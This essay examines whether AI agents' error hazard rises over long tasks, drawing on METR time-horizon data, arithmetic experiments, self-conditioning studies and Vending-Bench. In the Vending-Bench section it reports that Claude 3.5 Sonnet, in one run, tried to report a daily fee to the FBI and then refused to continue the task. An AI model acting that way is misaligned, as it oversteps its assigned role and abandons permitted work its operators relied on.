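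The method compares different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent completes 45 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of two-hour tasks. If these figures described a single task, the agent would have a 55 percent chance of failing in the first hour and about a 21 percent chance in the second. The overall failure rate falls, even though the hazard within each task is constant, because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by the end of the first hour. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

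Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. A Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 across tasks is compatible with any *k* of 0.6 or more within each task, including values above 1. With only one attempt at each task, no amount of data can show which within-task value is correct.

Repeated attempts help because they show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others of the same length, then differences in difficulty explain much of the curve's shape, and the hazard within each task must be rising faster than the curve suggests. In an older release of METR's data, Zhao's method indicated a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models. In a newer release, it did so for nine out of ten, but for none when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated.

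These results also depend on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that takes an hour in total. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step it had to multiply its current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step problem. A follow-up traced most of the difference to the longer lists in the prompt, although they added just 144 tokens. The assumption failed here, and it may fail for METR's tasks too.

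### First errors in a long calculation

The same experiment provides more direct evidence of a rising hazard. If a problem's hazard is constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For example, a 90 percent chance for the first 24 implies at least 81 percent for all 48. On average, Qwen3-8B's success rate for all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points below this minimum. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell short by 13 points on problems with 96 steps.

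Because a run counted as a success only if it contained no errors, earlier mistakes could not have caused the decline. The arithmetic did not get harder either. Finding the fortieth entry in a list may be harder than finding the fourth, but Qwen3-8B also fell 35 points short on a version that wrote out every sum in full, with nothing to look up. This is the best evidence that a language model can show something like fatigue. But it comes from two fairly small models doing simple arithmetic, and it shows only that the hazard rose for some of the problems.

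A person might do worse late in a long task because they try less hard. Qwen3-8B did not seem to reduce its effort in this way on the original version, where it wrote 144 tokens per step on short problems and 195 on long ones. On the version with nothing to look up, it wrote slightly fewer tokens per step on long problems, 48 compared with 54 on short ones. These figures do not show how the model divided its work between early and late steps.

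### Errors that lead to more errors

Models can also get worse because they have already made mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words with a number for each. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation continued. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its own previous total, so the fall was not just due to earlier wrong totals.

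The decline could have come from the conversation's growing length or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect. Accuracy fell in models of every size as the proportion of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, because another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

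Reasoning models did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to answer correctly instead of continuing a pattern. They also work through each turn without their reasoning from earlier turns, and their reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. Asking ordinary models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

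These findings are compatible with Zhao's, although both of Zhao's models were reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors affect a new turn, while Zhao measured first errors within a single long answer. Self-conditioning cannot make a first error more likely, because it begins only after an error has occurred. It matters most in tasks that can still succeed after one mistake but not after several.

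*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 attempts by agents at software engineering, computer use and science tasks. In the first two fields, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Across all three, agents that made a mistake completed the task only 30.5 percent of the time. Software agents often recovered without noticing their mistakes, because they responded to error messages and test results. Computer-use agents more often noticed the mistake but stayed stuck.

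Difficult tasks produce clusters of errors too, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that difficulty may explain part of such patterns. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. That average includes runs that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't separate a rising chance of a first error from the after-effects of earlier errors. The nine models tested were also old.

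### Running a vending machine

Longer jobs can go wrong in stranger ways. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. Each model had to order stock, set prices and collect the takings over up to 2,000 turns, usually using around 25 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and stock at the end. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, finished with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong.

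Most of these breakdowns began with a simple misunderstanding, though they look like exhaustion. An agent would read that a delivery was due on a certain day, try to restock the machine that morning before the goods had arrived, and draw the wrong conclusion when this failed. In its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, found that the daily fee was still coming out of its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a financial crime. It then refused to continue. In its best run, it kept to a sensible routine for far longer, so the length of time it had been running does not explain the difference.

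A full memory doesn't seem to explain it either. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, although they could keep notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled this window after 51 days on average but kept making sales until day 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped on day 25, long before its window would have been full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Nine models are too few to rule out a connection, but GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token window than with 30,000, and best with 10,000.

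The models in this test are several generations old. A later version of the test, Vending-Bench 2, extends the job to a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026). *AutoVend* also introduces its own test, with machines at several sites.

### How long a job current agents can do

METR's estimates of *T* have risen quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. If the hazard were constant, a *T* of 12 hours would mean 80 percent success on tasks of just under four hours and 10 percent on a 40-hour task.

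Models have improved since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds that measuring what models can do is becoming harder. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published the same month, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time of *T* changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the estimates of *T* itself 2.3 times too high or too low.

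*T* can rise without an agent tiring less, as when the hazard is halved at every point in a task but still changes over time in the same way. Ord noted that *k* had changed little as models improved, so most of the gain seemed to come from lower hazards throughout. Ord's comparison gives no sign that newer agents tire less, although Zhao's proof means that it cannot show what happened within tasks.

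### Starting again

Clearing an agent's context window can help when the window's contents are making its work worse. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models that answered without reasoning. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a 48-step problem as a new problem, with the correct halfway value. The model's failure rate was then only about 1 to 5 percent per six-step block, much as it was on short problems. The new problem also had shorter lists, so the improvement may not have come from removing the old reasoning.

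Whether a reset helps depends on the hazard. Suppose an agent with a *T* of one hour has a four-hour job. It can work straight through or start afresh every hour with a perfect record of its progress. If each fresh start is like beginning a new one-hour task, the agent has a 6 percent chance of finishing the job without a fatal error.

| How the hazard changes | Success in one run (%) | Success with a reset every hour (%) |
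|---|---|---|
| Falls (*k* = 0.6) | 20 | 6 |
| Stays the same (*k* = 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Rises (*k* = 1.5) | 0.4 | 6 |

A reset therefore helps an agent whose hazard rises over time, much as rest helps a tired person. If the hazard falls over time, the agent does better to continue, because each reset returns it to the point where its hazard is highest.

Checking the work is more useful than a reset alone. If someone can check the work reliably at the end of each hour and have the agent redo it when it is wrong, each hour's work takes two attempts on average, so the four-hour job takes about eight hours of attempts. If nobody can tell whether the work is sound until the end, one run in 16 succeeds, assuming a constant hazard, and the job takes an average of 64 hours of attempts. The hourly check must be dependable because a new run that starts from a wrong value will continue from it, without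 the history that might have exposed the mistake.

Resetting an agent also loses information. A person who takes a break recovers from some of the fatigue and still remembers the job, but an agent keeps only what it or its developer saved. Most deployed agents therefore lose information between jobs unless they keep notes, and notes can preserve an error, as Claude's did when it played Pokémon.

Summaries keep only part of the history, and an agent may not be able to tell which details it will need later. Mittal compared agents that could see their full history with agents that had only a record of the current state and the most recent turns. Each time the job doubled in length, the odds of success fell by about 36 percent with the full history and by about half with the shortened one. The opposite happened when GPT-4o mini ran its vending machine. Shortening the history probably helps when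 most of it is irrelevant or wrong, and hurts when the agent still needs the information that was removed.

Developers can also have several fresh copies attempt the whole job and keep the best result. No copy then has to take over another's unfinished work, but each attempt takes as much computation as the first, and someone has to identify the best result. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to make that choice, which raised success from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on a set of computer tasks and from 75.6 to 78 percent on a set of software problems.

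Fresh copies also tend to fail at the same tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. A tired worker can hand a problem to a rested colleague who thinks about it differently, but a fresh copy has the same weights as the one it replaces and will often make the same mistake.
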